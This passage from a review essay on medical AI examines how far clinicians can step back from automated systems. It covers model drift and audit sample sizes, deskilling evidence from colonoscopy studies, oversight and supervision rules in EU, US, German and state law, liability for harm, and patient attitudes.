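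Someone also has to act on bad results, and the team that installed a system may be reluctant to admit that the system should go back a stage. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) recommends that someone outside the team, such as a safety office or a patient body, have the power to trigger at least one kind of review.

Poursoltan and colleagues write that the stages need not follow one another and that review before action may remain the right arrangement for many uses. The pathway in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026), a review of AI for joint replacement, never removes the surgeon, who can override every result.

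These proposals are reasonable, but neither Zabolotnii and colleagues nor Saini and colleagues report a trial showing that patients do better in hospitals that follow their stages. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in routine practice. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026) also recommends setting criteria in advance for suspending a system or restoring an earlier version, but it presents its controls as ideas for future testing.

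## How long clinicians can stay away

The evidence that justified removing a check starts to go out of date as soon as the check ends. The software's accuracy can change, and the clinicians who would take over again can get out of practice. How long they can safely stay away depends on how fast each of these happens and how soon the hospital would notice.

### Why a system's accuracy changes

A model learns from records or images that particular staff made with particular machines at a particular time. Its performance can begin to drift when any of these changes.

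- **Patients.** A hospital may start to serve a new district, or a disease may become more common.
- **Equipment.** *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested models that diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound. After an update to the imaging software, some models coped well and others did not.
- **Treatment habits.** A new guideline can change which patients get a test, and models often use test orders as clues. *Validation is not enough* warns that the habits a model learns from health records can vary substantially from year to year.
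- **The AI itself.** A new version can change what a score means, as happened with the software used in MASAI.

This problem arose when researchers tested Google's mammography software in the English health service. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, they first ran it on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services. It detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%. They then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibrating.

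At a specificity of 94.3%, the software wrongly flags 57 of every 1,000 healthy women. If a new scanner raised all the scores slightly and specificity fell to a hypothetical 90%, the software would wrongly flag 100, even if it ranked the images as well as before.

Other systems have drifted after hospitals started to rely on them. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration that raised more false alarms over time, so a smaller share of the patients it flagged were truly at risk. It also cites a study in which updating models that predict kidney injury could improve their performance. Drift is not inevitable, though. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a test of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, in which 91% got worse over time, but it warns against treating that figure as an estimate for medical products.

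### What a weekly audit would catch

Suppose software handles 1,000 cases a week without review, and clinicians audit 50 of them at random. The software makes errors in 0.5% of cases until a new scanner doubles the rate to 1%. Patients now suffer five extra errors a week. But the audit finds, on average, one error every two weeks instead of one every four, and chance could easily produce that difference.

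The number of audited cases needed to detect the rise is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With rates of 0.5% and 1%, n is about 1,600. Those cases would contain about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. At 50 cases a week, the audit takes 32 weeks, during which about 160 extra errors occur.

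The table compares this audit with three alternatives. The third row assumes that the software can pick out the 100 least certain cases each week and that these cases contain half of all errors, before and after the rise.

| What the hospital checks | Cases needed | Weeks to detect the rise | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random cases a week | 1,600 | 32 | 160 |
| All 1,000 cases a week | 1,600 | 1.6 | 8 |
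| 50 of the 100 least certain cases a week | 310 | 6 | 31 |
| Every patient's outcome, known after 12 weeks | 1,600 | 14 | 68 |

Targeted sampling is much faster because errors are more common in the cases it covers. People interviewed for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, a study of skin cancer software, suggested a similar approach, in which a clinician reviews every case where the AI has low confidence or suspects cancer. But if the new scanner causes the software to give wrong answers with high confidence, the extra errors will be among the other 900 cases and a targeted audit will miss them. A hospital therefore needs to audit some random cases too.

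Outcome data cover every patient, but they arrive late. A wrong dose may show up in a blood test within days, while an interval cancer can take two years to appear. Both outcome data and auditors miss some errors. If the auditors in the first row caught only half of the errors, they would need about 3,200 cases and 64 weeks.

A hospital can also work backwards from the harm it will accept. If it will accept at most 20 extra errors before it detects the rise, it has four weeks to detect it and must audit 400 random cases a week. Auditing 50 a week is enough only if the possible errors are mild or something else gives an earlier warning.

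One such warning is a change in the software's inputs or outputs. If it normally flags about 100 of every 1,000 cases and one week flags 150, something has almost certainly changed. The software may still be right, because the patients may be sicker, but the hospital knows at once to audit more cases.

### Who was supposed to watch

These calculations assume that somebody does the audit. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts on medical AI, most of them in the United States, for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Ten worked in clinical informatics, and the others were clinicians, computer scientists and specialists in law or ethics. The interviewees widely recognised that models get worse over time, but the researchers found no structured, well-resourced plan for maintaining them, even at large academic hospitals.

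When the researchers asked who should monitor the systems, many interviewees were unsure or named somebody else. A computer scientist said that machine learning researchers were not responsible for making sure a system worked well in a hospital, and that IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to do it. Hospitals often count on clinicians to notice problems, which a legal expert compared to taking every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper.

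In practice, monitoring depended on people who took an interest, or on chance. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so the first step was to check each model at least once a year. In the audit example, 260 extra errors could build up between yearly checks. Another interviewee described a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The interviewee did not say that this system used AI, but any model that relied on its results would have received bad data during that time.

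Owens and colleagues offer two explanations. Hospitals fear being left behind, so they prioritize new tools over maintaining old ones. They may also benefit from not looking for harm, because they are not always liable for harm they did not know about. The interviews support the first explanation more directly than the second, which draws heavily on earlier sociology. The study is small and recruited people partly through personal contacts, so it cannot show how many hospitals have the problem. However, *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it.

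The interviewees suggested practical ways to close the gap. One wanted something like a car's service manual, with a check of the data and the model's performance every three months. Another pointed to US hospital laboratories, which must appoint a director who is responsible for the quality of their tests. *High Time for Pathology AI* proposes adding thresholds at which a department investigates or suspends the software, and a plan for returning to the previous version. Someone still needs the time and authority to act when a system crosses a threshold.

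### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

If a hospital suspends its software, clinicians have to do the work themselves. They may no longer be able to because of *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through disuse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

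Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

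The researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

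The study's own figures are another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations *with* AI, also below the original 28.4%. That difference could be due to chance. But if the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the AI should have made up for it. Either their attention had dropped in all examinations, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost the same, and these are the adenomas most likely to become cancer.

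Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study's percentages are the share of examinations with at least one growth of five millimetres or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

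| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors appeared to do better than at the start, but the improvement almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between the doctors. Some of them did only a few examinations in the last phase.

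This result does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian study could also have missed a decline in finding growths smaller than five millimetres. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

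A Japanese study came closer to the Polish arrangement because doctors used AI in some rooms and worked without it in others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from three years and found no decline in adenoma detection in examinations without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, though three more years of experience could explain that. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without AI and 16 in those with it. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways they had not measured, and they recommend interpreting their result cautiously.

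*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori have since described that study as a way to generate hypotheses and want trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Trainees who never learn the skill

AI may also keep trainees from acquiring skills in the first place, a problem that Natali, Marconi and colleagues call *upskilling inhibition* in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*. Trainees normally become experts by working through increasingly difficult cases under supervision. If software supplies the answers, they may miss the hard practice they need to learn to find answers themselves.

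A before-and-after study works for experienced doctors, but new trainees have no earlier level of skill to compare against. To detect this in trainees, researchers need to compare those who learned with AI to those who learned without it, once both groups are working alone.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison and reported that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so the result could easily be due to differences between the doctors rather than their training. Results from the less experienced doctors in Norway don't test the effect of AI on early training, because each doctor had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

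Trainees can learn what a flat growth looks like from the markers AI puts on the screen, but they may also learn to watch for markers instead of searching the bowel wall. They might keep the benefit if they searched first and then switched on the AI for a second look, although they would need more time for each patient.

### How much practice is enough

Nobody can yet reliably tell hospitals how fast clinicians lose skills when AI takes over their work. Natali and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and articles on deskilling, many of them interviews or conceptual papers, and reported a lack of systematic evidence on how, when and for whom it occurs.

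The colonoscopy studies are a poor guide to longer absences because none of the doctors stopped performing colonoscopies. In the later Polish period, doctors still did 47% of examinations without AI. If the decline was real, doing almost half of the work unaided did not prevent it. In Japan, where half of the examination units had AI, unaided performance did not decline over three years. The results therefore differed even though the share of unaided work was roughly the same, and neither study shows how a doctor who worked unaided once a month would perform.

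In a published letter on the Polish study (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", meaning periods of routine work or simulation without the software. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Both ideas are sensible, but they report no trial of either and do not specify how often clinicians should practise.

AI-off practice can also leave patients worse off. In Norway, experienced doctors found about as many growths without AI as with it, so switching it off for them would have made little difference. Less experienced doctors found growths in 39.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it. The doctors who may most need unaided practice could therefore be the ones whose patients it would harm most. Simulation could give them practice without that harm, if it resembles the real work closely enough.

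Measuring one doctor's unaided skill can take years. By the formula used for the audit, detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 330 colonoscopies without AI. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in three months, so a hospital would need almost two and a half years to detect that fall in one doctor. For work such as reading X-rays, a hospital could get an answer in days by giving clinicians old images with known diagnoses.

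### The fallback gets worse as the software improves

A clinician who handles only the cases the software escalates gets less practice each time the software improves. Suppose a service escalates 20 cases a week and the clinician mishandles 10% of them, or two. If an update halves escalations to ten and the clinician's error rate then rises to 15%, they mishandle 1.5 cases a week, so patients still benefit. The error rate would have to double to 20% for the loss of skill to cancel the gain.

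An outage changes this calculation. If the software stops for a week, all 1,000 of the service's cases go to people who are used to handling ten. If the same error rates applied, the rise from 10% to 15% would mean 50 more mishandled cases that week, not counting any caused by rushing. Outages do happen, as with the coding error in Aberdeen's breast screening.

The clinician is also likely to face the hardest cases with little practice at ordinary ones. A doctor who sees hundreds of normal scans learns how much they vary, which helps the doctor recognise an abnormal one. A doctor who sees only escalated cases may not learn this. Slower judgment from lack of practice is also dangerous when a clinician has only minutes to take over.

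Giving the fallback work to fewer people would partly solve this. If two clinicians share 20 escalations a week instead of ten, each sees ten rather than two, but the service then depends on both being available. A remote centre that covers several hospitals could give more people enough practice, at least with images and messages. This wouldn't work for anaesthetists, who have to be close enough to reach the patient.

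### Skills that may lapse

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing a skill is not always harmful, because when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist who no longer has to search every frame might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall or to decide which growths matter. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it unsafe only when institutions don't preserve the abilities people need if the automation is missing, faulty or misleading.

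They compare AI with calculators and autopilots. The calculator supports their case well, because a broken one is easy to replace and a second one can check the first. The autopilot supports it less well. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills, which a pilot may need if the autopilot fails in the air and can't be replaced.

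Clinicians can therefore safely let a skill lapse if three conditions hold. First, patients must be able to wait until the software is working again, or another system that does not share its faults must be able to take over. Second, the software's errors must be detectable without the skill, for instance through a later test. Third, clinicians must not need the skill for their other work.

Annual eye screening for diabetes comes close to meeting these conditions. If the software fails, most patients can wait a few weeks or a clinic can send the photographs to a remote reader, so a family doctor does not have to know how to grade a retina. The remote reader and the people who audit the software still need that skill. Sedation does not meet the first condition, because a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait for a repair. Somebody close by has to stay in practice at opening an airway,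 however rarely they have to step in.

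## What rules require and who answers for harm

A rule on medical AI could state how close and how competent a clinician must be, how quickly they must respond, and how long they may leave a system unchecked. Most existing rules cover competence and leave the rest to hospitals and developers. Rules for supervising nurses and technicians are often more specific.

### European law on human oversight

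Under the EU's AI Act, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, overrule an output and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital that uses such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

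Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output. A radiologist who follows an AI's reports through the day could satisfy it, and perhaps a duty radiologist could too. The article doesn't specify how close the clinician must be, how quickly they must respond or how often they must check. It does require a "stop" button or something similar, which would help a patient in the middle of an automated infusion but not one whose wrong X-ray report went out an hour ago.

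The same article sets a much more precise rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators wrote no similar rule for medical tasks, although they could have.

The oversight duties do not yet apply to medical AI. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for the second group. That group includes most medical devices, although simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves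 are not high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems*. A grace period also exempts many systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so some of the oldest medical AI may remain exempt for years after 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the technical standards that companies need to comply with the AI Act were late. It also weakens the requirement for organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

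The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit particular duties where device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal would remove medical AI from the Act's direct requirements and regulate it through device law alone. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, expects much of the Act's content to return anyway, because the Commission could write specific requirements for AI in medical devices, including on human oversight. Those requirements could supply the missing details, such as how soon an anaesthetist must reach a patient under automated sedation.

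In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) accept that a human check of every output is not always practical or necessary, and suggest tiers of oversight that increase with the harm a patient could suffer. But they would keep a human in the loop for diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out both autonomous retinal screening and the later phases of Utah's pilots, so their tiers would have to separate diagnoses that can wait for a second test from those that can't.

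### American, international and German rules

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
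3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The exemption therefore assumes a competent human in the loop who has time to think. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that a professional making an urgent decision may not have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations, so software for such decisions did not qualify. This is one of the few rules that connect oversight with speed, though it doesn't specify how many minutes a reviewer needs. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed a different part of the guidance and said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

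Software that authorises prescriptions itself doesn't fit the exemption, because it sends a decision to a pharmacy instead of a recommendation to a professional. Utah's agreement with Doctronic waives only state rules, so it leaves open whether the FDA may regulate the software as a device.

When the FDA regulates a device, it can set conditions specific to it. It let IDx-DR report results without a clinician's interpretation, and it required an anaesthesia professional to be "immediately available" for Sedasys. The most specific federal rules on how far a clinician can be from an automated system are therefore in decisions about single devices, and a hospital cannot simply apply them to a different device.

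WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health states that humans should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. WHO issued its recommendation on reading tuberculosis X-rays by software alone the same year. The two positions are compatible if control means choosing the threshold and deciding on treatment after a confirmatory test. But the ethics guidance does not specify how close to a decision a person must be to control it. It suggests that professionals, patients and designers agree on where human supervision is needed, which leaves that decision to each project.

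German law is much more precise about who decides whether to X-ray a patient. Under the Radiation Protection Act, a physician or dentist with certified expertise in radiation protection must first decide that the benefit outweighs the risk. Software may suggest a scan but cannot make this decision. The physician must normally be able to examine the patient in person.

The Act makes an exception for teleradiology, in which the expert works from elsewhere, and its conditions come close to a definition of "near the loop". Another doctor and a qualified radiographer must be with the patient. If the case requires it, a physician with the certified expertise must be able to arrive within the time that emergency care allows. The remote expert must be regularly and closely involved in the hospital's clinical work, and anyone with this certification must refresh it at least every five years. However,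 the Act sets no specific arrival time, and a course every five years is not the same as regular practice. The reserved step comes before the image is taken, so this provision does not decide whether AI may read it.

### Who says when full automation is appropriate

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues found that Singapore's guidelines leave this question open. They advise increasing automation only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. That is sensible, but two hospitals could follow this advice and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

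The paper appears to have examined the earlier edition of the guidelines, which Singapore's Ministry of Health has recently updated. In *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How*, Tan (2026), a minister of state for health, says the new edition sets out responsibilities throughout an AI system's life. He told a conference in August that officials must move from "assuring outputs to assuring actions" once AI can act. He asked what authority such a system should have, which decisions must remain human and whether staff could stop it quickly. These are the right questions, but a hospital needs answers to them for particular tasks.

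A few bodies have given such answers for individual tasks. WHO has done so for tuberculosis X-rays, and NICE has recommended autonomous skin assessment in England while hospitals collect more evidence. Utah comes closest to a general rule. It sets numbers of cases to be reviewed and minimum rates of agreement, but only for companies with a temporary waiver. No national regulator has issued a comparable general standard.

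There is even less guidance on how long clinicians can go without practice. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues report that the National University Health System, one of Singapore's public hospital groups, has introduced "AI-free periods" to prevent deskilling. They suggest working out which skills clinicians need to keep instead of imposing the same AI-free periods on everyone. Hospitals are not legally required to take either approach.

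### How the law supervises people

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has long had rules for tests that technicians carry out under a physician's supervision. It assigns each test one of three levels:

- Under *general supervision*, the physician directs the work overall and is responsible for the staff's training and the equipment, but does not have to be present.
- Under *direct supervision*, the physician must be in the office suite and immediately available, but not necessarily in the room.
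- Under *personal supervision*, the physician must be in the room during the test.

Regulators could assign supervision levels to AI systems in the same way. Retinal screening might need general supervision, while automated sedation might need direct or personal supervision. The level is set for each task, so a clinic does not have to decide for itself how dangerous each test is.

Medicare's supervision levels also share a weakness with the Sedasys rule, because "immediately available" has no limit in minutes. Since 2026, physicians have been able to provide direct supervision for many services by live video, though not by telephone alone. Video is good enough when a technician has a question about an image, but it helps much less when a patient has stopped breathing and nobody in the room can open the airway.

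State rules for nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe, also set time requirements. More than half of US states let them practise without a physician's supervision, in some cases after a period of experience. Missouri, by contrast, normally requires a nurse practitioner to work with the supervising physician continuously present for at least a month before working without the physician on site. After that, a physician must review at least 10% of the nurse's charts every 14 days, and at least 20% of those in which the nurse prescribed controlled drugs. Missouri has also limited the driving distance between the two, with exceptions. Tennessee's rules call for review of 20% of charts every 30 days.

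The table compares these rules with those written for AI.

| Rule | How near | How competent | How fast | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not stated | Competent, trained and with authority | Able to stop the system, no time limit | No interval between checks |
| US decision-support exemption | Reviews before acting | Health professional | Must have time to review | Not stated |
| German radiation law | On site, or remote with someone able to arrive | Certified in radiation protection | Within the time emergency care allows | Refresher every five years |
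| Utah's Doctronic agreement | Before action, then after it | Physician licensed in Utah | No deadline | 250 patients, then 1,000, then monthly samples |
| Medicare direct supervision | In the office suite or on video | Physician or other authorised practitioner | "Immediately", no time limit | Throughout the procedure |
| Missouri nurse practitioners | Continuously present for the first month | Physician | Not in the review rule | Review every 14 days |

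For AI, a regulator could similarly require a period with a physician present, a fixed interval between reviews and a larger review sample for riskier drugs. Utah's agreement with Doctronic includes the first two in some form, but its 5% to 10% sample doesn't increase for blood thinners or steroids.

Other features depend on the supervised person being human. A nurse practitioner has a degree, has passed an examination and knows a great deal outside any one task. She can usually tell when a case is beyond her ability and phone someone. She can also lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking her work. Software may fail to recognise an unfamiliar case, and an update can suddenly change its behaviour, so good performance before an update may be a poor guide to performance afterwards.

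Reviewing a fixed share of charts also becomes harder at scale. If a nurse practitioner sees 200 patients in two weeks, a supervisor who reviews 10% of her charts reads 20. If software handles 10,000 cases in that time, 10% is 1,000 charts. At four minutes each, reviewing them takes about 67 hours, or most of one doctor's working time for the two weeks.

Those 1,000 charts provide much better evidence. If they contain no serious errors and the cases are independent, they rule out error rates above 0.3%, while 20 error-free charts rule out only rates above about 14%. Doctors in different clinics can also pool their reviews of the same software version because every copy works alike, which they can't do for different nurses. Chart review was never strong statistical evidence that a nurse was safe. It supplemented her training, licence and judgment, so a regulator who copied only the percentage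 would omit most of what made the arrangement reasonable.

### Laws that tighten or loosen the requirement

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed professionals can still use AI for administration and some supporting work, but AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions. It can draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it, and it may not conduct therapeutic communication with clients even if a therapist watches every message. A related Nevada law, passed the same year, bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

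The Illinois ban avoids the difficulty of supervising thousands of open-ended conversations. It also prevents a company from showing that a particular chatbot, monitored by a therapist, would be better than a waiting list. The ban exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, so people can still take the same problems to self-help software with no clinician involved.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in the US Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill would remove a federal obstacle but leave states and the FDA to set the review period, response time and minimum standard of accuracy.

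### When a clinician approved the output

Suppose software recommends renewing a blood thinner for a woman who has developed a stomach ulcer, and nobody has asked her about bleeding. She takes the tablets, bleeds badly and wants compensation. Whom she can hold responsible depends partly on the clinician's role in the decision to renew.

If a physician approved the renewal, the injured patient would probably first make a claim against the physician and the physician's employer. In a malpractice case, she has to show that the physician's care fell below the legal standard and that this caused her injury. In Singapore, according to Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues' summary of a legal analysis by Chan, the standard is whether the physician followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts and that is logically defensible. Courts judge this by what the physician knew at the time. But accepted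 practice changes as AI improves, so a doctor can't be sure how much checking a court will expect.

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" in US law, in which doctors can face blame both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues warn that a rule requiring doctors to document every override may push them towards accepting the AI's advice.

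Price objects to giving the physician the final responsibility. Regulators can test a product centrally and hospitals can test it locally, but much of the remaining work falls on the individual clinician, which he calls a "hefty burden". He argues that this poorly reflects how modern medicine works. Michelle Mello, the Stanford scholar who warned of scope creep in Utah, takes a more practical approach. In a 2024 New England Journal of Medicine article, she and Neel Guha advised hospitals to assess a tool's legal risk by how likely it is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm they could do, and how likely injured patients are to receive compensation. By that test, a signature does little to reduce the risk if reviewers seldom catch errors.

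The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because a nominal reviewer absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A physician who has to approve 60 prescription renewals an hour has one minute for each. If the software never asked about bleeding, the record she sees will look normal. Her name is on the prescription, but her employer set the pace and the developer wrote the questions.

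This does not excuse every reviewer. If the record mentioned the ulcer and the physician had time to read it, she made the mistake herself. Van de Sande and colleagues' four conditions offer a fair test, because a reviewer who had the knowledge, time, authority and means to intervene had real control. If the hospital denied her one of these, it should bear more of the responsibility. US law already allows some of this, since employers generally answer for their employees' negligence and patients can sometimes sue a hospital for its own unsafe procedures.

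### When the clinician was on call

If nobody phoned the on-call physician, she never knew about the patient, and it would be hard to show that she was careless. The dispute would then be about the escalation rule: whether the software should have included a question about bleeding, whether the answer should have triggered a call, and who decided that it should not.

If somebody did phone, a written time limit makes it easier to show that the answer came too late. A hospital that promised an answer within 30 minutes and took 90 has broken its own standard, and the patient can cite that. Without a stated limit, lawyers can argue about what "promptly" meant. A fixed response time makes a service more accountable as well as safer. That accountability may be one reason companies and hospitals are slow to put a limit in writing.

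Some legal scholars want liability to depend on how autonomous a system is, so that developers bear more of it as clinicians step back. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues see a difficulty in this, because their 20 interviewees, all in the United States, disagreed about what makes medical AI "agentic". Systems that companies sold as independent also usually worked under close human control. This vagueness can let developers, hospitals and regulators each shift responsibility to others; for example, a company could advertise a system as autonomous but describe it in court as an assistant.

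A contract could prevent much of this by stating who could stop an action, what they could see and how soon they had to respond, instead of giving the arrangement a label. The woman's lawyer could then ask which of these people had a real chance to prevent her bleed, regardless of what the brochure called the software.

### When no clinician was involved

With no clinician involved, responsibility falls on the developer or the organisation that chose to use the system. AMA policy is that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, and must accept it and carry suitable insurance. If an organisation forces clinicians to use AI in a way that stops them reducing the risk, the AMA wants the organisation to be liable. These positions protect the AMA's members, but they also place liability on those who can change the software or the way staff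 use it.

The maker of IDx-DR already accepts liability by contract. Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers its AI and holds it to the same standard as a doctor. Insurance helps ensure that an injured patient gets paid, and an insurer may demand safety data that the company would not otherwise collect.

The price of insurance could also indicate risk. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 led to a successful claim, and the average payment was $500,000. Claims would cost $50 per renewal, while Doctronic charges $4. To keep the cost of claims below $4 per renewal, fewer than one renewal in 125,000 could lead to a successful claim. By the rule of three, showing this would take 375,000 renewals without such a claim. But even a cheap policy would mainly show that claims were rare, and injuries could be more common because many injured patients never sue.

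An uninsured claim can fail for reasons unrelated to the patient's injury. Chan's analysis suggests that a developer may escape a negligence claim if the system learned in a way that made the harm unforeseeable. This could reward developers for building systems that are hard to predict. In the United States, a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, also blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. If such a device worked without a clinician, a patient it harmed might have neither a clinician to sue nor a viable claim against the manufacturer.

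The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient can claim for harm from a defect without proving that the developer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient still has to show that the software was defective, which is difficult if its published error rate allowed for such mistakes, for example one missed case in a hundred.

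Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues have proposed that governments license autonomous AI as they license clinicians. A system would have a defined scope of practice, work under supervision before it worked alone, and be overseen by a body that could restrict or withdraw its licence. This suits software such as a system that interviews patients about any symptom, whose abilities are too broad for approval as a device with one narrow purpose.

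The comparison with clinicians has limits here too. The threat of losing a licence works only if it affects the company that makes the software. Suspending a widely used system, unlike suspending one doctor, could leave thousands of patients without care on the same day. A licence would also have to state which software updates require a new assessment. And it would not pay the woman with the ulcer, so a licensing scheme would still need an insurer or a compensation fund.

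### What patients want and what they can refuse

Surveys suggest that many people are wary of care without a clinician, but their views depend on the task. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. About 65% would want AI used in their skin cancer screening, while 79% would not want a chatbot for mental health support. The survey is almost four years old, and many respondents had probably never used a modern chatbot.

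In a Dutch survey by Ongena and colleagues, 77.8% of 922 women did not support having AI read mammograms without a radiologist. Screening programmes that keep a human reader for every image therefore match what many women want, as well as what trials have tested.

*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. They were hopeful about medical AI, but all had concerns, including lower standards of care, alienation and loss of control. They also worried that disability, language, cost or a lack of technical skill could exclude people. For example, a triage robot might fail to understand someone with a strong accent or a speech impediment. The researchers chose participants for their variety, so the study can't show how common these worries are. In the system the researchers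 used as an illustration, a practitioner approved the findings, which suggests that keeping a human in the loop does not remove such concerns.

What people say about AI may differ from what they accept when it is convenient. In the ACCESS trial, every young person offered an autonomous eye test at a diabetes appointment completed it. But they had agreed to join a trial, and the alternative to this quick test was a separate appointment later. A survey that asks whether people would prefer a doctor, without mentioning the wait, leaves out the choice many of them face.

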